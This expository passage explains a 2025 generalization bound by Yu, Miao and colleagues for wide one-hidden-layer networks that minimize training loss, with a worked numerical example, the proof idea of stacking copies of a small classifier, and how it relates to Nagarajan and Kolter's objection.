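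Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, respond by changing the question. They bound the accuracy of networks that minimize the training loss, instead of the gap for every network in a class. The networks have one hidden layer of width W, an activation with Lipschitz constant K, and weights between −1 and 1. Suppose that W₀ hidden units are enough to classify all the data with a margin of c. For d inputs, every minimizer with more than W₀ units then has an error rate of at most about

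W₀/(cW) + d · K · (W₀ + c) · √(ln(4d)) / (c√m),

apart from constants and a small term for the failure probability. The bound improves as the network gets wider. With W₀ = 10, c = 1, K = 1 and d = 10, the first term is 0.01 for 1,000 hidden units and 0.001 for 10,000. The second term falls to 0.1 at about 4.5 million examples, whatever the width.

The proof compares the trained network with many copies of the small one. A network of width W has room for about W/W₀ copies, which together give a margin of about cW/W₀ and a very small loss. A minimizer's loss must be at least as low, so it must also have large margins on most training examples. The complexity of the class also grows in proportion to W, so dividing the complexity by the margin cancels the width. The argument works for both tanh and ReLU.

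Yu and colleagues still use a standard Rademacher bound in the last step, so their result does not refute Nagarajan and Kolter's objection. Their result covers a case the objection leaves open, because the explicit limit on the weights keeps the norms from growing with the size of the training set.
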